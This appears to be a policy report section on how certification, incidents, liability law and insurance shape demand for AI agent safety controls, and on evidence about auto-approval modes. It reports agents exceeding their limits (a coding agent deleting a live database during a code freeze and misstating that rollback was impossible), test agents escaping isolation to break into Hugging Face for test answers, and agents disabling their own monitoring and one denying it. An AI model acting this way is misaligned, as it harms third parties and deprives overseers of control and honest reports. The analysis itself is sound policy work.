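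AIUC-1 is becoming easier for buyers to use in ordinary purchasing. In October, the accountants' association AICPA joined AIUC to offer a review of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The new service combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). Vendors are already advertising the certificate. In November, the accounting-software company BlackLine announced that it was the first company of its kind to earn AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026).

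Zeltser, a security executive, considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence but warns buyers about its scope. The standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data. A certificate for an invoice agent that only drafts reminders would be weak evidence about a version that sends them. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business.

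AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents, and these roles could conflict. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave overly generous ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified dangerous agents. That answer is reasonable as long as the insurance business is large compared with the certificate fees.

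### When a certificate tells buyers something

A certificate solves the problem of the two sandboxes only if the weak one fails the inspection. Suppose certification costs each vendor $50,000 a year and each has 100 customers, or $500 per customer. The vendor with the better sandbox can then charge up to $5,000 for a certified sandbox that costs it $4,000. The other vendor can't get the certificate without building a good sandbox.

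If the inspection is so lax that both vendors pass, customers learn nothing from it and go back to paying $3,000. The better vendor has spent $500 per customer on the certificate, so it loses $1,000 per customer instead of $500. A strict inspection can still exclude small vendors. For a vendor with only ten customers, the certificate would cost $5,000 per customer, as much as the good sandbox is worth.

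IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, a general security standard, and of sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Delve denied fabricating reports, according to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026). If the allegations are true, buyers who asked for the right certificate got no protection from it and could not tell these audits from the ones honest vendors had paid for.

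Even genuine certificates may not help a buyer find a well-defended agent. Neelou and colleagues found almost no correlation between a vendor's certificates and its agent's scores on four defences. They excluded a fifth, monitoring, because a product needs a certificate to get full marks for it. The result is good evidence against treating SOC 2 as proof of a sandbox, but weaker evidence about AIUC-1, which was about a year old at the time and which they grouped with certificates that don't involve attacking the agent.

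Deeper audits could answer more of a buyer's questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more information isn't enough, because some safety details are rightly confidential and most outsiders couldn't interpret them. It proposes that independent auditors examine internal records and systems and publish conclusions that others can rely on. It describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the second, they get more access and examine the whole company. The top two are not yet feasible and would require much stronger proof. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

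The proposal concerns the developers of the most advanced models, so it would cover Anthropic and OpenAI but not necessarily a company that builds an invoice agent on their models. Two of the many contributors work for AIUC, and others work for organizations that audit or test AI, so some of them could benefit from more auditing. But the proposal also includes rules that would restrict auditors, including disclosure of financial ties and limits on a company's ability to shop for a lenient auditor.

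Any audit of an agent goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and suggest that they lapse automatically when the product changes significantly. Trajectory Labs' comparison of Claude Code and Codex, for example, was soon out of date. AIUC-1's quarterly tests help, but Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer should also ask for the latest test results.

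### Why a log is easier to sell than a sandbox

A customer can check an agent's log fairly well during a trial, for example by asking the agent to do ten things and looking for ten entries in the log. The trial might miss some gaps, such as sessions in another app that the log leaves out.

Testing a sandbox is much harder than testing a log. The customer can ask the agent to open a file outside its folder or connect to a blocked address. The sandbox has failed if the agent succeeds, but blocking every attempt shows only that it can stop the few attacks the customer thought of. The sandbox may also have annoyed people during the trial by blocking a connection they needed, which the log would not have done.

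A vendor may build a less valuable feature because buyers can verify it more easily. Suppose a log costs the vendor $1,000 per customer a year and saves the customer $2,000 in time spent on investigations. The customer can see that it works, so the vendor can charge up to $2,000 and earn up to $1,000. A good sandbox would cost $3,500 and be worth $5,000, but customers who can't distinguish it from a weak one will pay only $3,000, so the vendor builds the log instead.

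The 37% of products with better logging than prevention fit this argument but don't prove it, because logging may be easier to build and some vendors already had it. In the Quadrant, agents for managing cloud systems have the highest monitoring scores, and many come from companies that already made monitoring software. Certification also encourages logging, because auditors need records to inspect.

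Open code makes isolation easier to verify. Seven of the 30 products in the index, including Codex, publish the code of the harness around the model, so an expert can look for mistakes and tell everyone else. However, the expert's employer pays for the work, and other customers benefit for free. Vendors may also hesitate to invite scrutiny, because a published weakness raises a product's attack-surface score and can make a well-studied agent look worse than one that nobody has examined. Neelou and colleagues therefore tell buyers to read a clean record as "unexamined, not safe".

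With a guarantee, customers would not need to inspect the sandbox themselves. Suppose each vendor promised to pay for any loss that a good sandbox would have prevented. A vendor with a good sandbox would expect to pay nothing, while one with a weak sandbox would expect to pay $4,000 a year per customer. That is more than the $3,000 it saves by supplying the weak sandbox, so only the vendor with the good sandbox could afford to make the promise at that price. For the guarantee to work, the vendor would need enough money to cover a $500,000 loss, and both sides would have to agree on what the agent had done, which would be very hard without a log.

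## How incidents, liability, law and insurance create demand

Even without a guarantee, a vendor may pay for an accident, but only if the failure becomes public and somebody holds the vendor responsible. The vendor then has a reason to add a control if it costs less than the next failure would.

Suppose a control would cost a vendor $300,000 a year and prevent two accidents a year, each of which costs customers and outsiders $500,000. If nobody connects the accidents with the vendor, the vendor saves nothing by building the control. Now suppose each accident has an even chance of becoming public, and a public one costs the vendor $400,000 in refunds, lost sales and legal fees. Without the control, the vendor expects to lose $400,000 a year, so the control is worth building. If only one accident in four became public, the expected loss would be $200,000, and the vendor would not build the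 control.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing Replit's coding agent over 12 days. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data manually. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the app was a demonstration that used real data, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

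The accident was possible because Replit used one database for previews, testing and the live app, so an agent that was only supposed to be developing the app could reach the live data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded in a public post on 20 July. He wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible," as quoted by NDTV. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, and said Replit was separating development databases from live ones. He also announced a planning mode, in which users could discuss changes without the agent touching their code, and pointed out that users could already restore Replit backups with one click.

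Replit did then separate the databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes a trial release that gave developers a separate database by default. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent works with the development database, the published app uses another, and the two kinds of database have run on different infrastructure since 4 December 2025. The news reports mention a promised investigation but not its result.

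No court or regulator had to intervene. The refund can't have cost Replit much, but Lemkin had a large audience of potential customers, and a product that might delete their data would be hard to sell to them. Digital Watch reports that Replit considers the separation essential to building trust. It also protects people who never read an approval prompt, without inconveniencing them much. The case is less encouraging for people who aren't customers, because Lemkin was a customer with a public platform.

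### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents running on those models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, apparently to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies, had not agreed to take part. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to attack another company.

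Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the intrusion over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system but did not name OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

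OpenAI already had controls that might have prevented much of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had not applied the protections in its commercial products, including Auto-review, to these tests. Auto-review flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI later ran it on records of the incident. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

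The tests were meant to measure what the models could do, which was some reason to switch off protections that block actions. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can raise an alarm without changing a test's result. However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models being monitored. At that rate, a company that spends $50 million a year on computing for its models would spend another $10 million to monitor them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, cites experts who put the computing cost of OpenAI's investigation at $4 million to $15 million. One such incident could therefore cost about as much as that year of monitoring, before counting delays, legal fees or any losses at Hugging Face.

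The table separates what the two companies announced from the evidence that it happened.

| Company | Change announced | Evidence that it followed |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Separate databases for development and live apps | A trial release, then current product documentation |
| Replit | A planning mode | Masad described it as in development |
| OpenAI | A two-week pause in some training | OpenAI's own account, after the pause |
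| OpenAI | Monitoring of all tool-using training and tests for its more capable models | OpenAI's statement that it now requires this |
| OpenAI | Stronger isolation and less internet access | OpenAI's account of partial completion; in August some work was still waiting for upgrades |

Customers can check Replit's main change by looking at the product, but most of OpenAI's changes are inside its research systems, so outsiders depend on what the company reports. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A company can therefore install a monitor as promised and still not get the protection it expected.

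It is also unclear how much of the change was due to the break-in. According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company had just found that Astra, an unreleased model, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Eight days later, OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards in response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's abilities. Some of the changes would probably have come anyway, but perhaps more slowly.

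### California's lawsuit

State governments began to press OpenAI within weeks. On 3 August, Iowa led 15 states in demanding information from the company (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). California sued on 16 November, three months after OpenAI had announced its main changes, so the lawsuit can't have caused them, though fear of a lawsuit might have.

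The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes the economists' argument about externalities in legal terms. It says businesses and members of the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance (interference with rights a whole community shares).

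California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations. It also asks for $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI organizations for every proven violation of the unfair competition law. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each organization, the penalty would be $400,000, much less than the estimated cost of the investigation. If the court instead counted 100,000 misleading statements to customers by each organization, the penalty would be $500 million. A count that high is possible, since a California appeal court in 2022 upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing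 of medical implants, based on more than 100,000 violations.

OpenAI disputes the state's account. A company spokesperson says the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The allegations concern research systems rather than a commercial agent, and no court has yet ruled on them.

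The suit could still affect commercial products, because it treats a false safety claim as something a company can be punished for. That makes it riskier to advertise a weak sandbox as secure isolation. It also gives vendors a reason to promise less, as Cursor already does for its automated check. A cautious lawyer might prefer to describe even a good feature vaguely, because a state could later challenge a precise description in court.

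### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its logging and oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed uses, including choosing job applicants, judging creditworthiness, and running critical infrastructure. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people.

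An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore normally count as high-risk. The wholesaler's invoice agent probably would not, unless it also assessed the creditworthiness of individuals. An ordinary coding agent wouldn't count either, even if it could delete a production database. The Act classifies systems mainly by their use, but the harm from an agent often depends more on what it can access.

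| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The vendor | Build the system so that it automatically records events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14 | The vendor | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely |
| 19 | The vendor | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
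| 26 | The company using the system | Assign trained people with authority to oversee it, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Other laws can change the retention period, and banks keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Six months is at least 181 days, but Claude's downloadable audit log covers only the past 180. A company that used Claude for a high-risk purpose would therefore have to export the log regularly instead of relying on Anthropic's copy.

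Vendors of general-purpose agents may avoid most of these duties by not offering their products for high-risk uses. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general system a high-risk purpose can become the legal provider and take on the duties that would otherwise fall on the vendor. If a recruitment firm uses a general office agent to reject applicants, it may have to ensure that the agent has the logs and stop controls the Act requires. The firm can't easily add these to someone else's product, so it has a strong reason to choose a vendor that already supplies them.

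The original text applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's governments agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027, and to set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the new dates, a recruitment firm buying an agent in December 2026 has about a year before the rules apply. It may still want the log at purchase, because replacing an agent that staff already use would be expensive.

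A vendor or user that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The Act can therefore make a vendor pay for a missing log even if nobody has suffered a loss.

A separate EU law, the new Product Liability Directive, covers compensation after harm. It counts software as a product and lets people claim for some destroyed data. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. If a company fails to hand over evidence after a court orders it to, the court can presume that the product was defective. That makes a missing log more expensive for the company that should have kept it. But the directive excludes data that people use for professional purposes, so it would not have compensated PocketOS for its database.

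### The American approach

The US has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so federal pressure comes mainly from older consumer law and voluntary promises. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission is examining possible violations of consumer protection law and has asked both companies for documents on their safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

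The Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It often settles instead, and can seek penalties if the company breaks the settlement. Data-security settlements have commonly required a security programme and an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. A similar settlement with an AI company could keep pressure on it long after the publicity fades, though an inquiry may also end without action.

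The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, contains voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor can start by examining what a company already does, but customers will learn little from knowing that a company has hired one.

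These commitments apply to the largest AI developers, so they don't require a small company that builds invoice agents to include an audit log or limit what its agents can do. State law is broader in some respects. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. These companies can still argue that they took reasonable care or that somebody else was at fault.

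### Who pays under the contract

The vendor and customer have usually divided the losses by contract before a case reaches court. Business software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and tend to exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Vendors may promise to defend customers against certain claims, often over copyright, but that promise doesn't help much if an agent deletes a database.

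Under a limit of this kind, a firm with 20 Claude Enterprise seats at $20 a month could recover at most a year's seat fees, $4,800, plus its usage fees. If its agent caused a $500,000 loss, the seat fees would cover less than 1% of it. A company paying $180,000 a year for Agent 365 could recover up to 36% of the same loss, if its contract had the same limit and the vendor was at fault. The vendor's share of a loss depends mainly on how much it charges and only slightly on how much damage its agent can do.

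Large customers can negotiate a higher liability limit for particular losses, such as leaked data. They can also ask for prompt notice of accidents or the right to inspect the vendor's controls. Tsoy's result that the division of liability makes no difference assumes such bargaining. A developer who clicks "accept" on standard terms cannot bargain, and the price will rarely fall to compensate for the risk the developer takes on.

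Contracts give vendors another reason to use approval prompts. If the customer is responsible for actions that its staff authorize, a click on "yes" helps the vendor show that the customer bears the loss. The vendor therefore benefits from keeping the prompts even when it knows that people approve by habit. With an automated check, the vendor's product makes the decision, so the customer has a better argument that the product failed, although the contract may still put the whole loss on the customer.

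Outsiders, such as a company's customers, haven't signed these contracts. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about a fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger could claim from the airline because he had bought a ticket from it. If an agent had deleted the booking system instead, the airline might have had to pay thousands of passengers and been able to recover no more than a year's fees from the vendor.

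Such a chain of contracts puts most of the pressure on the company that deals with the injured people. That company is usually well placed to limit the agent's access, but it can't repair the vendor's sandbox. It can influence the vendor mainly by threatening to buy a different product.

### Insurance that leaves AI out

A company that can't pass a loss to its vendor may try to pass it to an insurer, but insurers have started to restrict cover for AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that insurers appear to be preparing to exclude AI risk. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) finds exclusions spreading through general liability policies and professional policies, which cover claims that a company's service or advice was faulty. It also warns insurance brokers that most of their clients haven't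 checked their cover.

AI exclusions in insurance policies vary greatly in scope. Verisk, which writes standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms arising from generative AI, while another removes cover only for harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for some of its policies for professionals and company directors. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, so a software company with that exclusion might have no cover for an accident in which an AI agent played only a small part.

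*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses the PocketOS deletion to introduce the problem. The table applies common policy terms to a similar accident.

| Policy | What it usually covers | Possible problem after an agent deletes a database |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injuries and damage to physical property | Standard US wording says that electronic data is not physical property |
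| Cyber | Restoring data and lost income after an attack, and sometimes after a system failure | The agent used a valid key, so the insurer may say there was no attack |
| Professional liability | Claims from customers that a service failed | An AI exclusion may remove the cover |
| AI-specific | Defined losses from AI errors | Most companies haven't bought one |

Cyber insurers are reconsidering their policies because of AI agents. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack, and that agents raise new questions about when a policy should pay. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, expects disputes because insurers didn't write conventional policies for agents. Some insurers have added coverage for AI instead of excluding it. In 2024, the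 cyber insurer Coalition extended its definition of a security failure to include certain events caused by AI. Whether that would cover an agent's accidental error depends on the policy's wording.

Exclusions could increase demand for controls, because a company that knows it must bear a $500,000 loss itself has more reason to prevent it. But many companies apparently don't know about the exclusions. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*) that insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company, DLTASKOP, sells evidence for pricing AI risk, so it would benefit if insurers took the problem seriously.

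A very broad exclusion can also be hard to apply. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that it could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A policy that excludes any use of AI treats a spelling checker much like an agent with access to a database. Such a policy gives the company no reason to limit the agent's access, since the exclusion would apply anyway. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions. They also suggest that governments buy only from AI developers with explicit cover for AI risks, which would make insurance a condition of some large sales.

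### Whether controls lower the premium

Suppose the customer in the earlier example has a 2% chance each year of losing $500,000. It buys a policy with a $50,000 deductible. The insurer expects to pay $9,000 a year in claims and charges $12,600, which also covers its other costs and profit. The customer is considering a permission control that costs $4,000 a year and halves the chance of an accident.

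Without insurance, the control would save the customer $5,000 a year. With insurance at a fixed premium, it saves only $500 in losses the customer still bears, so the customer won't buy it. If the insurer halves the premium when it sees the control, the customer saves $6,800 a year. Insurance can therefore weaken or strengthen demand for safety features, depending on whether the insurer can verify them and is willing to adjust the premium.

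So far, controls are more clearly linked to eligibility for insurance than to its price. AIUC, for example, insures agents that it has certified. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that has raised $10 million to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor would have a direct incentive to make its controls work, because it would pay for some of the accidents they failed to prevent. Neither example shows how much an insurer would reduce a premium for an audit log or narrower permissions.

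Insurers need claims data to set such discounts, and agents are too new to have produced much of it. Data from ordinary cyber insurance may be a poor substitute. Kenneally says that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Even if that figure is too high, a firewall or a strong password would not stop an agent that already has access. An insurer might reasonably give more weight to whether an agent can reach live data or backups.

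Logs help an insurer mainly after an accident, when it has to decide whether the policy covers what happened. They may still affect the premium if they make claims cheaper to investigate or help the insurer recover money from a vendor. A permission limit can prevent the claim, but the insurer has to know that the limit stays on, because a customer could show it a sensible settings file and let developers use bypass mode the next day.

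A company can lose its cyber insurance if its answers on the insurance form don't match its practice. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. Travelers said it discovered after a ransomware attack that the company used multi-factor authentication less widely than it had stated. The company agreed to cancel the policy. A firm would take a similar risk if it told its insurer that it had disabled bypass mode everywhere but had forgotten its developers' personal subscriptions.

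Requiring insurance could also help where a vendor is too small to pay for its accidents, because an insurer that covers the whole loss will account for it in the premium. Large customers could require this insurance in their contracts. However, the premium would reflect catastrophic losses only up to the policy's limit, and the largest losses may exceed any limit an insurer will offer.

### Paying for records instead of prevention

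This pressure may mostly produce paperwork, because a company can show a regulator a log or a signed policy more easily than it can show that an accident didn't happen. Brundage and colleagues worry that their own proposal for audits could become a "checkbox exercise".

The events before the Hugging Face break-in support the objection. OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams observed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI had the information, but the people who could have stopped the tests didn't understand its significance in time, so a rule that required only record-keeping would have changed little in May. OpenAI's new procedure adds a duty to act, under which staff are expected to pause the work if they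 can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

Requiring records can even reduce spending on protection. A customer with $4,000 to spend on an agent's safety could buy a $3,500 sandbox, but not if the law requires it to spend $1,000 of that on a log. The log may also be poor evidence, since Articles 12 and 19 don't require the kind of independent record that Figuera proposes.

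Human oversight can turn into paperwork too. Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, and it addresses their tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A company might try to comply by adding an approval prompt to every action. Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, so these prompts could produce a record of approval for every action while providing very little protection. Article 26 is more demanding because it requires the people overseeing the system to have the necessary competence, training and authority, but a regulator will find it easier to check their training certificates than to check whether they are paying attention.

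Duties to prevent harm also have problems. If a law only requires agents to be safe, companies have to guess how to comply, and if it requires a particular sandbox, it may soon be out of date. Narrow rules are easier to enforce. For example, a regulator could require that an agent be unable to delete both a live database and its backups with its ordinary credentials, and then test this. Such a rule would have directly addressed the PocketOS accident, whereas keeping six months of logs would only have helped to explain it.

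Records make it possible to hold companies responsible, which gives them a reason to prevent harm. Car-rental firms suing over a deleted database would need to show which agent deleted it, what access it had and who had allowed it. But a company that expects to be sued has a reason to keep as few records as possible, because its own log may be the best evidence against it. A legal duty to keep logs removes that choice, though it doesn't make anyone read them before an accident. The AI Act imposes no logging duty for agents outside the high-risk category.

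## What the features change in deployed agents

Most of the evidence on whether controls make agents safer in everyday use comes from the companies that sell agents. It has to account for both how much a control reduces harm in an average session and whether it leads people to use agents more often or for harder work, which creates more opportunities for accidents.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

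When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it published a comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026. The comparison covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured how severe any harm was, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

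Harm of severity level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so neither measures the chance that an ordinary session ends in serious harm. They also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and ten in each caused serious harm. If the systems flagged 160 of the manual sessions and 420 of the auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. A long session contains more commands that might look suspicious, so the systems could well flag more sessions in auto mode. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number flagged in each mode.

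Sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes. Auto mode was optional at the time, and some users turn it off for their most dangerous work. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's blog (Vorwerck, 2026), Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, says he checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, the manual sessions contain more of the work in which an agent could delete a production database. That would raise the manual rate even if prompts and auto mode protected people equally well.

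Errors by the grading model may also have favoured auto mode. Many of the classifier's known misses are actions that it wrongly treated as authorized. If the grading model made the same mistake, it would have recorded those actions as requested by the user, and the 2.4% would not include the harm they caused.

The result agrees with the experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Auto mode is therefore probably at least as safe as prompts for a typical developer, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. The comparison also leaves out bypass mode, and people who switch from it to auto mode probably gain the most protection.

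### An experiment with people outside software

Automated checks did less well in an experiment without a vendor's backing. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no professional software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve each action, another had an automated check, and a third wrote rules in advance.

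| | Approved every action | Automated check | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The automated check let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, it blocked nothing itself, so the 53.9% reflects people's own decisions. Removing almost half the prompts did not make people more likely to refuse the bad actions. This is a concern for household agents such as Muse, which prompt only for sensitive actions in the hope that people will read the prompts. However, 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone, so the experiment could not show the main benefit of removing prompts.

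People who wrote their own rules did worst. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. Yan added some people to this group later without random assignment, which makes the comparison a little weaker. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a customer's satisfaction with a permission system may be a poor measure of how well it works.

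Even so, these participants refused far more often than Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that Yan's prompts described each action in plain language and named the amount or recipient.

Better information can help automated checks too. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested ways of approving coding agents' commands. When the approver saw only the command, 44.1% of the dangerous cases ended in harm, and the approver also blocked 52% of the harmless cases that resembled them. Showing it the whole conversation cut harm to 17.6% but raised false blocks to 61.8%. When it saw the command together with evidence of its effects, harm fell to 1% and it blocked none of the harmless cases. A check can become both safer and less annoying if the vendor builds a way to observe a command's effects before they become final.

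Results are worse for agents that operate a whole computer. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, an unguarded agent completed 62.2% of tasks safely. In the other 37.8%, it reached the goal but broke at least one safety constraint. Adding guardrails improved the results only slightly.

### Higher output and satisfied customers

Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for others to review and merge). The company attributes this to fewer interruptions. But busy developers have the most reason to turn auto mode on, and they would submit more code with or without it.

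*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a study of tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers, suggests that this kind of selection matters. Engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying GitHub's command-line agent than those who had created none. Among those who tried it, the busiest engineers had 31% higher odds of continuing to use it. The study was about agents in general, not auto mode, but auto mode may well attract the same people.

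The difference could also come from how many days people use an agent. The Microsoft engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they used none, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on at least five days. They therefore merged about 31% more in weeks with five or more days of use than in weeks with three, a larger difference than Anthropic's 25%. Auto mode may have encouraged its users to work with the agent on more days, or they may already have been doing so. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also caution that people may use agents most in weeks when their tasks are easier.

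Adopting a command-line agent at all raised engineers' output by an estimated 24%, so it would be surprising if removing the prompts added as much again. Auto mode probably caused some of the 25%, but the published figure isn't enough to tell how much.

Anthropic's four customer accounts better show how the feature changes people's work. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated approving every command, but the company thought skipping the checks was too dangerous. One engineer, Kai Zhou, had started building his own automated check before auto mode came out. He told Vorwerck about an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready in the morning. Auto mode made a new kind of use possible here, because Nuro would not have approved such runs without it.

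At Gusto, auto mode partly replaced bypass mode, so its main effect may have been to better protect work that engineers were already doing. About 10% of one team's session records since mid-May include a blocked action, so the check does intervene, but some of the blocked commands may have been harmless.

Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. It had previously maintained lists of approved commands by hand. Adobe has agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. Its engineers now review the finished changes, when they can judge the whole result, instead of being interrupted in the middle of the job.

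None of the four companies reports how many accidents it had before and after the change. Anthropic also had reason to choose customers who were happy with the product. And these companies have other protections that a small firm might lack. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands outright, and Gusto sends its agents' connections to outside tools through a server that limits what they can do.

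### How supervision changes with experience

Users were already giving agents more freedom before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

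Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. If so, a high rate of automatic approval is less alarming, because users are still supervising the agent.

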